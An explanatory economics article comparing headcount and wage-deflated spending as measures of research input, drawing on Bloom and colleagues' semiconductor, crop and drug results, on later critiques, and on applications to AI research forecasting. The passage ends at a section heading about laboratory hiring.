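# Headcount and wage-deflated spending as measures of AI research input

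## What the two measures count and when they agree

Research input, or research effort, is the quantity of resources that goes into finding new ideas in a given period. Economists and AI forecasters mostly measure it either by counting the people doing research or by dividing research spending by a wage, which converts dollars into a number of people. The two methods give similar trends for much of modern industry, but they can give very different trends when researchers' pay rises sharply or when most of the money buys machines, both of which have happened recently at AI companies.

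The choice matters because nobody observes the productivity of research directly. Economists infer it from how fast a technology improves and how much research went into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation at the heart of many theories of economic growth:

Ȧ/A = α × S

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and Ȧ/A is its proportional growth rate. S is research input, and α is research productivity, which equals the growth rate divided by research input. The equation is the simplest form of what economists call an idea production function.

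Because the definition above uses proportional growth, research productivity can fall even when the same effort keeps adding the same absolute amount. The economist Matt Clancy gives the example of American corn in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay for the OECD. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. That yearly gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1.0% at the end, so research productivity fell by a third. Some critics think constant absolute gains should not count as a decline. That dispute is about how to measure output, so the choice of input measure doesn't settle it.

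If a series for research input grows one percentage point a year too fast, measured research productivity will grow one point a year too slowly, and vice versa. Bloom and colleagues' online appendix (2019) gives an example from computer chips. Adding one point a year to the growth of the wage used to deflate spending slowed the growth of measured input and changed the decline in research productivity from 6.8% a year to 5.8%.

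Forecasts of AI progress often use a ratio of growth rates. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the general equation Ȧ/A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, where A is the level of technology, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort at a given moment. When input and technology both grow exponentially, λ/β equals the technology's growth rate divided by the input's growth rate. For algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given level of AI performance requires less computing power, this ratio is the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and, from staff counts at leading laboratories, that input grows by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year).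 The return is therefore roughly 1.07. If input had actually grown twice as fast, the same efficiency gains would imply a return of about 0.53.

### Counting people

Headcount is the number of people doing research, regardless of their skill, hours or pay. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics, recommends counting on a fixed date, because a total over a whole year can include the same person twice.

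Many people do research for only part of their time, so the manual also defines a full-time equivalent, which is the hours a person spends on research divided by the hours in a normal working year. Someone who spends 30% of a full-time job on research counts as 0.3. Someone who spends 40% of their time on research and works only half the year counts as 0.2. This is the manual's main staff statistic for international comparisons. Each person is capped at one, so a full-time researcher who works eighty-hour weeks counts the same as one who works normal hours.

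A headcount also depends on which people it includes. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow group in a young field can grow far faster than a broad one simply because it starts from a lower base. A count of staff at a few leading AI companies is narrow in this sense. It also usually includes everyone on the payroll, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that the number of employees may not grow at the same rate as the number of researchers.

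### Turning money into people

Nominal research spending is spending measured in the dollars of the day. The *Frascati Manual* counts wages, bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes as labour costs. Stock-based compensation (pay in shares or rights to shares) is awkward to count because the recorded expense is set by accounting rules and depends on the value of the shares and the timing of the award. Equipment is awkward too, because the manual counts a machine's full cost in the year of purchase and excludes depreciation, while company accounts normally spread the cost over the machine's working life. If a laboratory buys $1 billion of chips, the full amount counts as that year's spending under the manual, but the company's accounts show a much smaller expense for the year.

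To turn spending into a quantity, one divides it by a price, called a deflator. An ordinary price index would remove inflation, but growth economists prefer a wage. Bloom and colleagues explain why with a model in which research uses up goods as well as labour, so that new technology arrives in proportion to real spending R: Ȧ = αR. Dividing both sides by A gives Ȧ/A = αR/A. As A rises, spending must rise equally fast just to keep the growth rate steady. Anyone who divided the growth rate by R would then find research productivity falling, even in a model economy where a fixed population sustains steady growth for ever. But wages in that economy also rise with A. Rewriting the equation with a wage w gives

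Ȧ/A = (αw/A) × (R/w)

and in steady growth both factors on the right stay constant. A fall in measured productivity now means something: a constant number of people can no longer sustain constant growth.

Dividing spending by a wage gives wage-deflated spending, or the effective number of researchers, which is the number of people the money could hire if it all went on pay. Some deflators are outside wages, taken from the wider economy, such as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which Bloom and colleagues used. Others are the researchers' own pay, such as a laboratory's average pay per employee. The choice between the two can reverse the direction of a result, though published work does not always discuss it at length.

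An example in Clancy's essay shows how the effective number of researchers differs from the actual number. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, with inflation already removed. Dividing spending by salary gives an effective number of 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on staff, the industry employs only 500 scientists in each year. The other half, which buys equipment and materials, grows from $10 million to $40 million. Each scientist in 2000 therefore has four times as much to work with, but the measure does not rise. Clancy explains that this is deliberate, because a richer economy ought to be able to equip its scientists better, and the measure is meant to test whether that is enough to keep progress going.

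### The identity behind both measures

Let L be headcount, w the researchers' average pay, v the outside wage and R total nominal research spending. The staff bill is wL. The labour share, s, is the fraction of spending that goes to staff, so s = wL/R and R = wL/s. Dividing by the outside wage gives

R/v = L × (w/v) × (1/s)

Wage-deflated spending is headcount, multiplied by researchers' pay relative to everyone else's, multiplied by one over the labour share. In growth rates, the products become sums:

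growth of R/v = growth of L + (growth of w − growth of v) − growth of s

Headcount and wage-deflated spending grow at the same rate if researchers' pay keeps pace with the outside wage and labour's share of research spending stays constant. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on any theory of how research works. The levels of the two measures may still differ, as 1,000 and 500 do in Clancy's example, but a constant factor of two doesn't affect their growth rates.

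The table below extends Clancy's example with two invented variations on the year 2000. In one, researchers' pay doubles while the outside wage stays the same. In the other, pay is unchanged and non-staff spending triples.

| | People employed | Own pay | Outside wage | Staff bill | Other spending | Labour share | Total ÷ outside wage | Total ÷ own pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 500 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10m | $10m | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
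| 2000 | 500 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $40m | $40m | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2000, pay doubled | 500 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $80m | $40m | 67% | 1,500 | 750 |
| 2000, other spending tripled | 500 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $40m | $120m | 25% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Headcount is 500 in every row. When pay doubles, spending divided by the outside wage rises by only half, because the pay rise also raises the labour share, which offsets part of the increase. If spending is divided by own pay instead, measured research input falls from 1,000 to 750, although staff and equipment are unchanged, because the same $40 million of equipment now equals the pay of 250 researchers instead of 500. When v equals w, the identity simplifies to R/w = L/s, so a higher labour share lowers the result.

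If a study leaves out equipment spending and divides the staff bill by the same staff's average pay, the result is wL/w = L, which is headcount. This can still be sensible, for instance when a company publishes its payroll and average pay but not its staff numbers. But the result cannot serve as independent evidence that headcount was the right measure.

In American data, the two measures stay fairly close over long periods. Bloom and colleagues compared wage-deflated US spending with a count of full-time-equivalent researchers and found the two series very similar. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) reports that from 1968 to 2019 the number of US research workers grew by 2.10% a year, while research spending divided by the average research wage grew by 2.45%. Over the whole period, the first rose about 2.9-fold and the second about 3.4-fold. Because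 the deflator is the researchers' own pay, the gap implies that labour's share of research spending fell by about 0.35% a year, or roughly a sixth in total, though some of that may be a mismatch between the sources for people and for money. The gap is small enough that it would change few conclusions about the whole economy.

The two measures agree partly because the labour share is moderate. *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, from the US statistical agency for science (NCSES), puts the research that companies performed in the United States in 2020 at $537.6 billion. Salaries and benefits made up $300.0 billion of that and stock-based compensation another $48.3 billion, for a labour share of about 65%. For computer systems design, the NCSES figures for 2022 imply about 74%. With shares like these, 1/s lies between about 1.3 and 1.5. It cannot fall below 1, but it can rise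 a great deal. An industry that went from spending 65% of its research money on staff to spending 10% would multiply its wage-deflated input by 6.5 without hiring anyone or raising anyone's pay.

Labour's share of AI research spending could keep falling. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the share that goes on computing power, which is roughly one minus the labour share, and expects it to increase as AI systems take over work that people used to do. If a laboratory automated half its research and hired nobody, its headcount would not grow, however much more research it did. Wage-deflated spending would at least include what the laboratory spent on computers.

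### Which question each measure suits

Headcount suits questions about people, such as how many researchers a country has trained or whether a field is drawing talent from neighbouring fields. It does not account for how good those researchers are. A quality-adjusted headcount partly corrects for this by weighting each group of workers by its relative pay in a base period. If senior scientists earned three times as much as technicians in the base year, each senior scientist counts as three technicians in that year and every later one, so a later pay rise does not count as more research.

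Spending divided by an outside wage suits questions about what the rest of the economy gives up. An effective number of 1,000 means that funders have spent the equivalent of 1,000 graduates' pay. Bloom and colleagues see another advantage in weighting people by their pay, since less talented recruits will tend to earn less. That argument assumes that pay tracks ability. When employers bid against each other for a fixed group of researchers, the same people cost more. Most of the increase is a transfer from employer to researcher, and the rest of the economy gives up no more engineers.

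Neither measure is a good guide to how much research gets done. Erdil and colleagues note that doubling the money need not double the effective input once a field is already large, and that dividing by a wage may not correct for this if the last researcher hired is less productive than the average one. Wage-deflated spending can also understate input when computing power gets cheaper. If its price halves and a laboratory's budget stays the same, the laboratory can buy twice as much experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, but its wage-deflated spending does not change.

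The usual remedy is to give each input its own price. Dougherty, Inklaar and colleagues (2007) did this for manufacturing research in six countries, and their results differed substantially from those based on economy-wide prices. Most of the difference came from using separate prices for research labour and for materials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies a similar idea to AI by averaging the growth of staff and of computing power, weighted by their shares of spending.

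Even then, the total depends on how well machines can replace people. Growiec and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how readily one replaces the other, is 0.7 to 0.8 in American research. A value below one means that extra machines help less and less unless the number or productivity of the people using them also rises. Extra people also help less and less without more machines, and Growiec and colleagues think this has been the problem in the United States. When they include research capital as an input, they find no downward trend in overall research productivity. They attribute to scarce equipment what Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas getting harder to find.

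## Moore's law and US growth: the study that made wage-deflated spending standard

Economists first used counts of scientists to argue that research was becoming less productive. In the growth theories of the early 1990s, a permanently larger research effort makes an economy grow permanently faster. Jones (1995) proposed a simple test of these theories in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. If a country's growth rate has stayed flat for a century, anything that supposedly raises growth permanently must have stayed flat too, unless another change happened to offset it.

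The US growth rate has been very steady. Jones pointed out that a straight line fitted to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929, then extended to 1987, would have given a forecast only about 5% too high. But research effort had grown exponentially. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose more than fivefold in the decades after the early 1950s, and Jones (2002) found that their share of the workforce tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. The theories predicted that this would speed up growth, but it didn't. A second article, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), kept research as the source of growth but changed the model so that a bigger research effort no longer raises the growth rate permanently.

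The fall in research productivity appears even when research input is measured by headcount, so dividing spending by a wage did not create it.

Defenders of the older theories replied that a growing economy makes more kinds of products. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of scientists, each product has as many scientists as before, and research on each one could be just as productive. To test this, Bloom and colleagues, including Jones, had to look at single industries, where the available data is often research spending. They therefore needed a way to convert spending into a measure comparable to a number of scientists.

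### The lab-equipment derivation

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by a wage and justifies this with what growth theorists call a lab-equipment model. The paper tests the hypothesis that a fixed population can sustain steady exponential growth. The full derivation shows why spending divided by the wage stays constant if that hypothesis is true.

Let Y be the economy's output, K its capital (machines and buildings), N its workforce and A the level of technology. Output follows a standard production function, with a constant a between 0 and 1:

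Y = K^a × (A × N)^(1−a)

Dividing both sides by Y^a and rearranging gives

Y = (K/Y)^(a/(1−a)) × A × N

In steady growth, capital and output rise at the same rate, so K/Y is constant. Output per worker then rises as fast as A.

People consume some of the output, invest some of it in new capital, and spend the fraction r on research. Research spending is therefore R = rY. New technology arrives in proportion to that spending, so Ȧ = αR. Substituting for R and then for Y, and dividing by A, gives

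Ȧ/A = α × (K/Y)^(a/(1−a)) × r × N

If the workforce and research's share of output are both fixed, the right side of the equation is constant, so technology grows at a constant rate. A permanent increase in r would permanently raise the growth rate, which is the prediction Jones had tested.

The last step brings in the wage. Workers earn a fixed fraction b of output per worker, so w = bY/N. Spending divided by the wage is then

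R/w = rY ÷ (bY/N) = rN/b

Output cancels out, leaving the size of the workforce and the share of output spent on research, both of which are constant under the hypothesis.

Suppose a country has a million workers who each produce $50,000 a year, it spends 2% of its output on research, and the wage is half of output per worker. Research spending is $1 billion and the wage is $25,000, so dividing one by the other gives an effective number of researchers of 40,000. If technology grows by 2% a year, output per worker reaches $100,000 after about 35 years. Research spending is now $2 billion and the wage is $50,000, so the effective number is still 40,000. Someone who measured research input by inflation-adjusted spending would see it double while growth stayed at 2%, and would wrongly conclude that research had become half as productive. Dividing spending by the wage shows that research productivity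 hasn't changed.

GDP per person can replace the wage as the deflator. In the model, wages are a fixed fraction of output per worker, so dividing spending by either one removes the same growth.

The derivation is less help in choosing whether to deflate by researchers' own pay or by an outside wage. Bloom and colleagues call the deflator both the economy's wage rate and the research wage. The two are identical in the model because it has only one kind of worker, but they can differ in real data. The argument depends on a wage that rises in step with technology across the whole economy, and the salaries of one profession may not do that during a hiring boom. This favours an outside wage, which the study used.

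A single-good economy is also a simplification, and adding more products could break the link between wages and technology. Bloom and colleagues note that the result still holds in one standard extension, where the number of products grows with the population. In another, wages grow faster than the technology of any one product, so measured research productivity would rise if the hypothesis were true, and a fall would be even stronger evidence against it.

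### College graduates' income as the deflator

Bloom and colleagues measured the wage as the mean personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. Before 1991 the series covers men with four or more years of college, and for 1939 to 1967 it comes from a compilation of historical statistics. No such series existed for the 1930s, so they extended it backwards using GDP per person.

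"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives two reasons for preferring spending to a count of people. Spending covers equipment and materials, which a headcount leaves out. It also weights researchers by their pay, so if a field hires its best people first, later and weaker recruits will earn less and add less to measured input. For example, a laboratory with 100 scientists earning $100,000 each might hire 100 more at $50,000. Headcount doubles, but spending on pay rises from $10 million to $15 million. With a deflator of $100,000, the effective number of researchers rises from 100 to 150.

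The claim that pay measures talent also affects the study's choice of λ, the exponent on research input. λ is below one if extra researchers duplicate each other's work or are less able. Bloom and colleagues set it to one in their main results, partly because they thought spending already allowed for weaker recruits. They added that research productivity would still trend downward even if the growth of research effort were halved. Studies of researcher quality can test whether pay tracks ability.

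Even if it does, the weights are only as good as the deflator. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less able, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledged this. Average graduate income would then have risen more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability, and dividing by it would make research effort appear to grow too fast. (Their own text says that this would overstate the rise in research productivity, but the bias goes the other way.)

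They checked the results with two other deflators. One was graduate income with an extra percentage point of growth a year, and the other was GDP per person. The table shows the average annual change in research productivity under each.

| | Period | Graduate income | Graduate income plus 1 point a year | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | −4.1% | −4.4% |
| Semiconductors | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
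| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | −8.9% | −8.7% |
| Wheat, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | −2.3% | −2.1% |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | +2.3% | +2.4% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | −2.5% | −2.4% |
| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | −11.1% | −10.1% | −10.3% |

The first column of results comes from the 2017 working paper. The appendix to the published article implies the same figures, because each extra percentage point of growth in the deflator adds one point to productivity growth. The working paper's summary table gives 5.3% for the US economy, but only the 5.1% in its text fits the appendix.

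The alternatives don't change the direction of the declines, but they have a nontrivial effect on their size. For semiconductors, a fall of 6.8% a year over 43 years compounds to about an 18-fold decline, while 5.6% a year compounds to about 11-fold. The new-drug decline shrinks by almost a third.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Under this assumption, research productivity falls by the same factor that research input rises, so the result depends entirely on the input series.

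Bloom and colleagues built the series by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, then dividing the total by the income of American graduates. The resulting series rose 18-fold. This is a rise in wage-deflated spending, although they describe it in the abstract of their 2020 article as a rise in "the number of researchers required". The number of people may have grown by more or less.

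A harder problem than the deflator was deciding which spending counted. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung research many things besides chips, and even Intel moved into other work. About 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% by 2010. Bloom and colleagues used such patent shares to estimate how much of a company's research was relevant, and tried several versions:

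| Spending included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average annual change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Every company weighted by its semiconductor patent share | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 11-fold | −5.6% |
| All research at specialist chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 26-fold | −7.6% |
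| Intel only, weighted by patent share | 347-fold | −13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, weighted by patent share | 352-fold | −13.6% |

The two largest figures are weak evidence of how much research grew across the industry. Intel was a young company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its effort grew from almost nothing. Studying only one fast-growing company would have confused the company's growth with the growth of research in its field. Even among the broader samples, the estimates run from 8-fold to 26-fold, a wider range than the alternative deflators produce.

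A post on the blog Nintil reworked the data for a narrower group, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the equipment companies, to separate the work of making transistors smaller from the work of designing chips. These companies' research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. The post divided this by the rise in American graduate income, from $48,450 to $92,898, and found that effective research had grown 8.1-fold. Deflating by consumer prices instead gives about 10-fold. The post reports 8.3-fold because it divides by 1.8, although its own inflation figure of 55.5% implies dividing by about 1.56. The choice of deflator therefore matters over twenty years, but not nearly enough to make research input flat.

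Nintil also questions whether American wages are the right deflator for companies in Taiwan and Europe. They probably aren't ideal, since a dollar of research spending buys different amounts of labour in different countries. But the result would reverse only if the wages these companies faced had risen about eight times as much as American graduates' income did.

### If chip engineers' pay had outrun graduate income

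Wage-deflated spending equals headcount times researchers' pay relative to graduate income, divided by the labour share. If semiconductor engineers' pay had grown one percentage point a year faster than graduate income between 1971 and 2014, their relative pay would have risen by about 54%. With a constant labour share, the 18-fold rise in measured input would then correspond to only a 12-fold rise in headcount, and research productivity per person would have fallen by 5.8% a year instead of 6.8%.

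Assuming a constant labour share overstates the rise in spending per engineer if higher pay raises that share, as it tends to. Suppose that staff accounted for 65% of research spending in 1971, about the share in American business research in 2020, and that engineers' pay then doubled relative to graduate income. If other spending per engineer kept pace with graduate income, total spending per engineer would have risen by 65% relative to the deflator, rather than by 100% as under a constant labour share, and headcount would have grown about 11-fold.

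If headcount had not grown, engineers' pay would have had to rise about 27-fold relative to graduate income to explain the whole 18-fold rise. An engineer who earned the average graduate income in 1971 would have been earning about $2.5 million a year by the end of the period. The average chip engineer earned far less than that, so I think the basic finding does not depend on whether we use headcount or spending.

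Equipment could also account for part of the rise. If labour's share of research spending had halved, wage-deflated spending would have doubled with no change in staff or relative pay. Company accounts generally report research spending as a single total, so the semiconductor series alone can't show how much of the 18-fold increase came from staff, relative pay and equipment.

The length of the period makes the result less sensitive to the choice of deflator, as much as the size of the trend does. If the labour share is constant, a doubling of relative pay adds about 1.6 percentage points a year to the growth of wage-deflated spending when spread over 43 years, but about 23 points a year when spread over three. A study of a short hiring boom could therefore reach a very different conclusion depending on its deflator, even with the same method.

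### The US economy, crops and cancer

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in the US economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Their measure of research input was investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property products, which are mostly research and development but also include software, books, music and films. Divided by graduate income, this investment rose 23-fold after the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold.

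Most of that 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because effort rose. The deflator matters more over periods this short. If the wage used to deflate spending grew one percentage point a year faster for twenty years, it would end up about 22% higher, and the decline would shrink from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.4.

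Counts of researchers, which don't depend on wages, also support the long-run result. Bloom and colleagues report that the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, grew 3.4-fold between 1981 and the middle of the 2010s. With China and Russia included, the number grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015.

The deflator also affects β, the exponent that measures how quickly progress gets harder. If λ is one and growth is steady, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. For the whole economy, β is a little over 3 with graduate income as the deflator, and 2.5 or 2.6 with the two alternatives. For semiconductors, it is about 0.2 with all three deflators, because chip density grew much faster than research effort. By this measure, progress became harder more slowly in chips than in the economy as a whole,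 even though research effort grew fastest in chips.

Some of the other cases are more sensitive to what counts as input. Between 1969 and 2009, wage-deflated spending on cotton seed research rose 10.6-fold, and research productivity fell by 3.4% a year. When research on crop protection, such as pesticides, is also counted, using the same deflator, spending rose 1.7-fold and research productivity grew by 1.3% a year.

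Bloom and colleagues had no good breakdown of spending by disease, so they measured research input by the number of scientific publications. Publications on cancer grew 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, and the years of life saved per publication fell by only 0.6% a year. Publications reporting clinical trials grew 14.1-fold, and years of life saved per trial fell by about 5% a year. It seems hard to know which count better measures effort. A count of papers also mixes input with output, since more productive researchers might publish more.

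### Studies with other countries, inputs and outputs

Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same approach to companies in China and Germany. According to Clancy's summary, companies in both countries needed more and more research to achieve the same proportional growth in measures such as sales and employment. The decline is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the United States. The results are weaker evidence for the input measure, because the study used the same method and would share any fault in it.

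Guzey and Rischel's 2021 critique of the study, as Clancy describes it, is mainly about output. They argue that most progress comes from entirely new technologies, which measures of existing technologies miss. That objection would apply equally if research input were measured by headcount. Doubts about the wage concern input, and the most direct reply is that the long-run trends are too large for any plausible deflator to reverse.

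Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, reach a different conclusion by counting patents as ideas. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records for all US private-sector companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. In their data, real research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same pattern Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per real research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell only among publicly listed companies, and even there, measures adjusted for patent quality rose.

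The two studies disagree because they measure research output differently. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth. Fort and colleagues count patents and separately examine how patents relate to growth. They find that this relationship has not weakened, and that other influences on companies' growth have become less favourable. The deflator can't explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for inflation but not for the growth of real wages. When wages outpace prices, dividing by a wage instead would make their input grow more slowly, so patents per unit of input would rise even faster.

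Fort and colleagues also tried to measure research input without relying on research surveys, which mostly cover large manufacturers. They used the payroll of research laboratories, then that of a wider group of management and professional offices, and finally each company's entire payroll. By these measures, a company that gives its researchers a raise appears to do more research even if it hires nobody.

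With these measures and with research spending, they estimated the percentage increase in a company's patents that goes with a 1% increase in its research input. For research spending, the figure rose from 0.26 to 0.48 between 1977 and 2016, and for the payroll measures it was generally flat or rising. Adjusting spending by a price index or by an outside wage gives the same estimates, because the statistical model includes a separate term for each five-year period, and dividing every company's spending by the same wage changes only that term. Dividing by each company's own wage could change the estimates, because companies that raised pay faster than their rivals would appear to have added less research.

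## Researcher quality: falling average ability and counts weighted by seniority

The share of American workers doing research rose from about 0.6% in 1960 to about 1.4% in 2017. If the people best suited to research tended to go into it first, this expansion lowered researchers' average ability. Part of the measured fall in research productivity would then come from weaker recruits rather than harder problems. Bloom and colleagues thought that measuring effort by spending already allowed for this, because weaker recruits earn less. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how far average ability fell and argue that dividing spending by a graduate wage does not correct for it.

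### Inferring ability from earnings

Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their earnings. In their model, each person has general ability, which is useful in any graduate job, and separate abilities specific to research and to other graduate work. A graduate's pay is the number of units of ability they have for their job, multiplied by the going rate per unit. People decide whether college is worth its cost, and graduates then choose between research and other work. Economists call this a Roy model, after A. D. Roy's 1951 article on earnings. The distribution of ability in the population stays fixed over time, but the mix of people who become researchers changes with the rewards and costs.

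The data come mainly from the US National Survey of College Graduates, which records people's occupation and main work activity. Ekerdt and Wu count someone as a researcher if they work in science, engineering or a related occupation and mainly do research or development. Because the survey only started in 1993, they applied its proportion of researchers in each occupation to census data going back to 1960. By 2017, college graduates had grown from 10.5% to 37% of workers, while the share of graduates who did research had fallen from 5.6% to 3.7%. Research therefore expanded because many more people went to college.

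Two patterns in earnings determine how strong the model's sorting by ability has to be. One is earnings inequality among graduates, which should rise if college expands by admitting people of lower ability. The variance of log earnings did rise, by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates.

The other pattern comes from people who changed jobs between survey rounds in 2010, 2013 and 2015. Researchers who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had earned about 20% more than those who stayed in other work. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who switch are close to the dividing line between research and other work. On that assumption, the marginal researcher is weaker than the average one, so drawing a larger share of graduates into research would lower average ability.

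Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. Graduates' choice between research and other jobs slightly raised researchers' average ability, because research took a shrinking share of graduates. Their July 2026 appendix puts the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021.

### How much of the productivity decline this explains

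Suppose technology grows by a steady 1.5% a year, the rate Ekerdt and Wu use as an example, and the number of researchers grows by 2.6% a year. Research productivity per person then falls by about 2.6% a year. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, which accounts for a little under half of that decline. (The 2024 draft gives the annual rate as 0.86%, which is 49% divided by 57, but its later results fit the compound rate.) Ekerdt and Wu likewise conclude in their newest abstract that the decline is half as large after adjusting for ability.

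The adjustment also lowers β, the exponent that measures how quickly progress gets harder, from about 1.72 to 0.93. In Jones's 1995 growth model, long-run growth in income per person equals population growth divided by β. With population growth of 1% a year, the adjustment raises predicted growth in income per person from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

These figures are sensitive to the headcount series. The 2024 draft also reports a sixfold rise in the number of researchers, which would be about 3.1% a year, not 2.6%. At that rate, β would fall from 2.1 to 1.3, and the adjustment would raise predicted growth by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.85.

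Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional because it depends on researchers' share of the workforce. If that share stops rising, average ability stops falling, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. Duplicated research, by contrast, can get worse for as long as the number of researchers grows, so it permanently lowers the return to adding people.

I find the direction of the ability estimate more convincing than its exact size. The model assumes that people with more general ability are more likely to go to college, so the earnings data determine only how strong that sorting is. Other research on education supports the assumption. Ekerdt and Wu also attribute the whole rise in graduates' earnings inequality to sorting, although inequality could have grown for other reasons. A rough calculation from the 2024 draft's formulas suggests that ability would still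 have fallen by more than 40% if sorting explained only half of the rise.

College also opened up to groups that had faced barriers, and some of the new graduates may have been at least as able as the earlier ones. The 2026 appendix tests an extreme version of this idea by attributing every difference between groups in the chance of becoming a researcher to ability. With groups defined by sex and race, the estimated fall in average ability is 53.1%, almost the same as the main result. Separating immigrants from people born in the United States reduces the estimated fall since 1970 from 37.6% to 31.7%. But this implies that the average immigrant has 85% more research ability than the average US-born person, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible.

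Evidence that does not rely on pay also suggests that average ability has fallen. Ekerdt and Wu compared the test scores of two generations in long-running US surveys of young people. Among those who went on to work in science or engineering, the later generation scored lower and its scores were more spread out. Other workers' scores did not change in this way.

They also compared inventors by the decade of their first patent, counting only patents granted in the first ten years of each career. In a given year, patents by inventors who started in the 2010s earned about 43% fewer citations per inventor than patents by those who started in the 1980s. This evidence is weaker because no analysis can fully separate an inventor's generation from their experience and the year of the patent. Newer inventors may simply need longer to learn their field.

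### Why dividing by a graduate wage misses the change

Suppose the pay for a fixed amount of ability rises fourfold while researchers' average ability halves. The average researcher's pay then doubles. If the number of researchers rises sixfold, the total ability employed rises threefold and the wage bill rises twelvefold. Dividing the wage bill by average pay gives a sixfold increase, which is just the increase in headcount. Getting the correct answer, a threefold increase, requires dividing by the pay for a fixed amount of ability.

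Ekerdt and Wu make this objection to Bloom and colleagues' method. Bloom and colleagues deflated research spending by the average income of all male graduates, not by researchers' own pay, but this makes little difference if researchers' average ability fell because college expanded. In that case, the average ability of graduates fell too, which is the bias that Bloom and colleagues acknowledged in their deflator. Their effective number of researchers has grown at a similar pace to Ekerdt and Wu's simple headcount since 1960.

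Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is close to the extra percentage point a year that Bloom and colleagues added to graduate income as a check. Adding 1.2 points instead would slow the decline in US research productivity from 5.1% a year to about 3.9%, if graduates' ability fell as fast as researchers' throughout the period from 1930. Falling ability could therefore explain a substantial part of the decline, but most of it would remain.

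### How statisticians weight workers by pay

Government statisticians deal with the same problem when they measure labour in the rest of the economy. An hour worked by a new employee usually produces less than an hour worked by an experienced one, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics points out in *Experimental Labor Composition for Detailed Industries* (2023). The Bureau therefore divides workers into groups by age, education and sex, and uses hourly pay as its measure of skill. It then calculates

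growth of labour input = sum over groups of (group's share of total pay × growth of group's hours)

The usual version, called a Törnqvist index, averages each group's pay share at the start and end of the period. If one group earns 60% of all pay and its hours grow by 10%, while the other group's hours stay the same, labour input grows by 6%. Subtracting the growth of total hours leaves the part that comes from a change in the mix of workers, which the Bureau calls labour composition.

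In semiconductor manufacturing, hours worked fell by 1.4% in 2021, but highly skilled staff did a larger share of the work. This raised labour composition by 2.4%, so labour input rose by 0.9% after rounding. Over longer periods, the adjustment for composition is usually small because an industry's workforce changes slowly. From 2005 to 2021, it lowered measured productivity growth in semiconductor manufacturing from 2.0% to 1.9% a year.

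The Bureau used to include a separate term for experience but dropped it, assuming that age and education already captured experience. A shift towards older workers therefore tends to raise the index. For a research laboratory, job level would probably be a better way to group people than age, since a 30-year-old may lead a team of older colleagues.

### A laboratory that hires juniors and pays its seniors more

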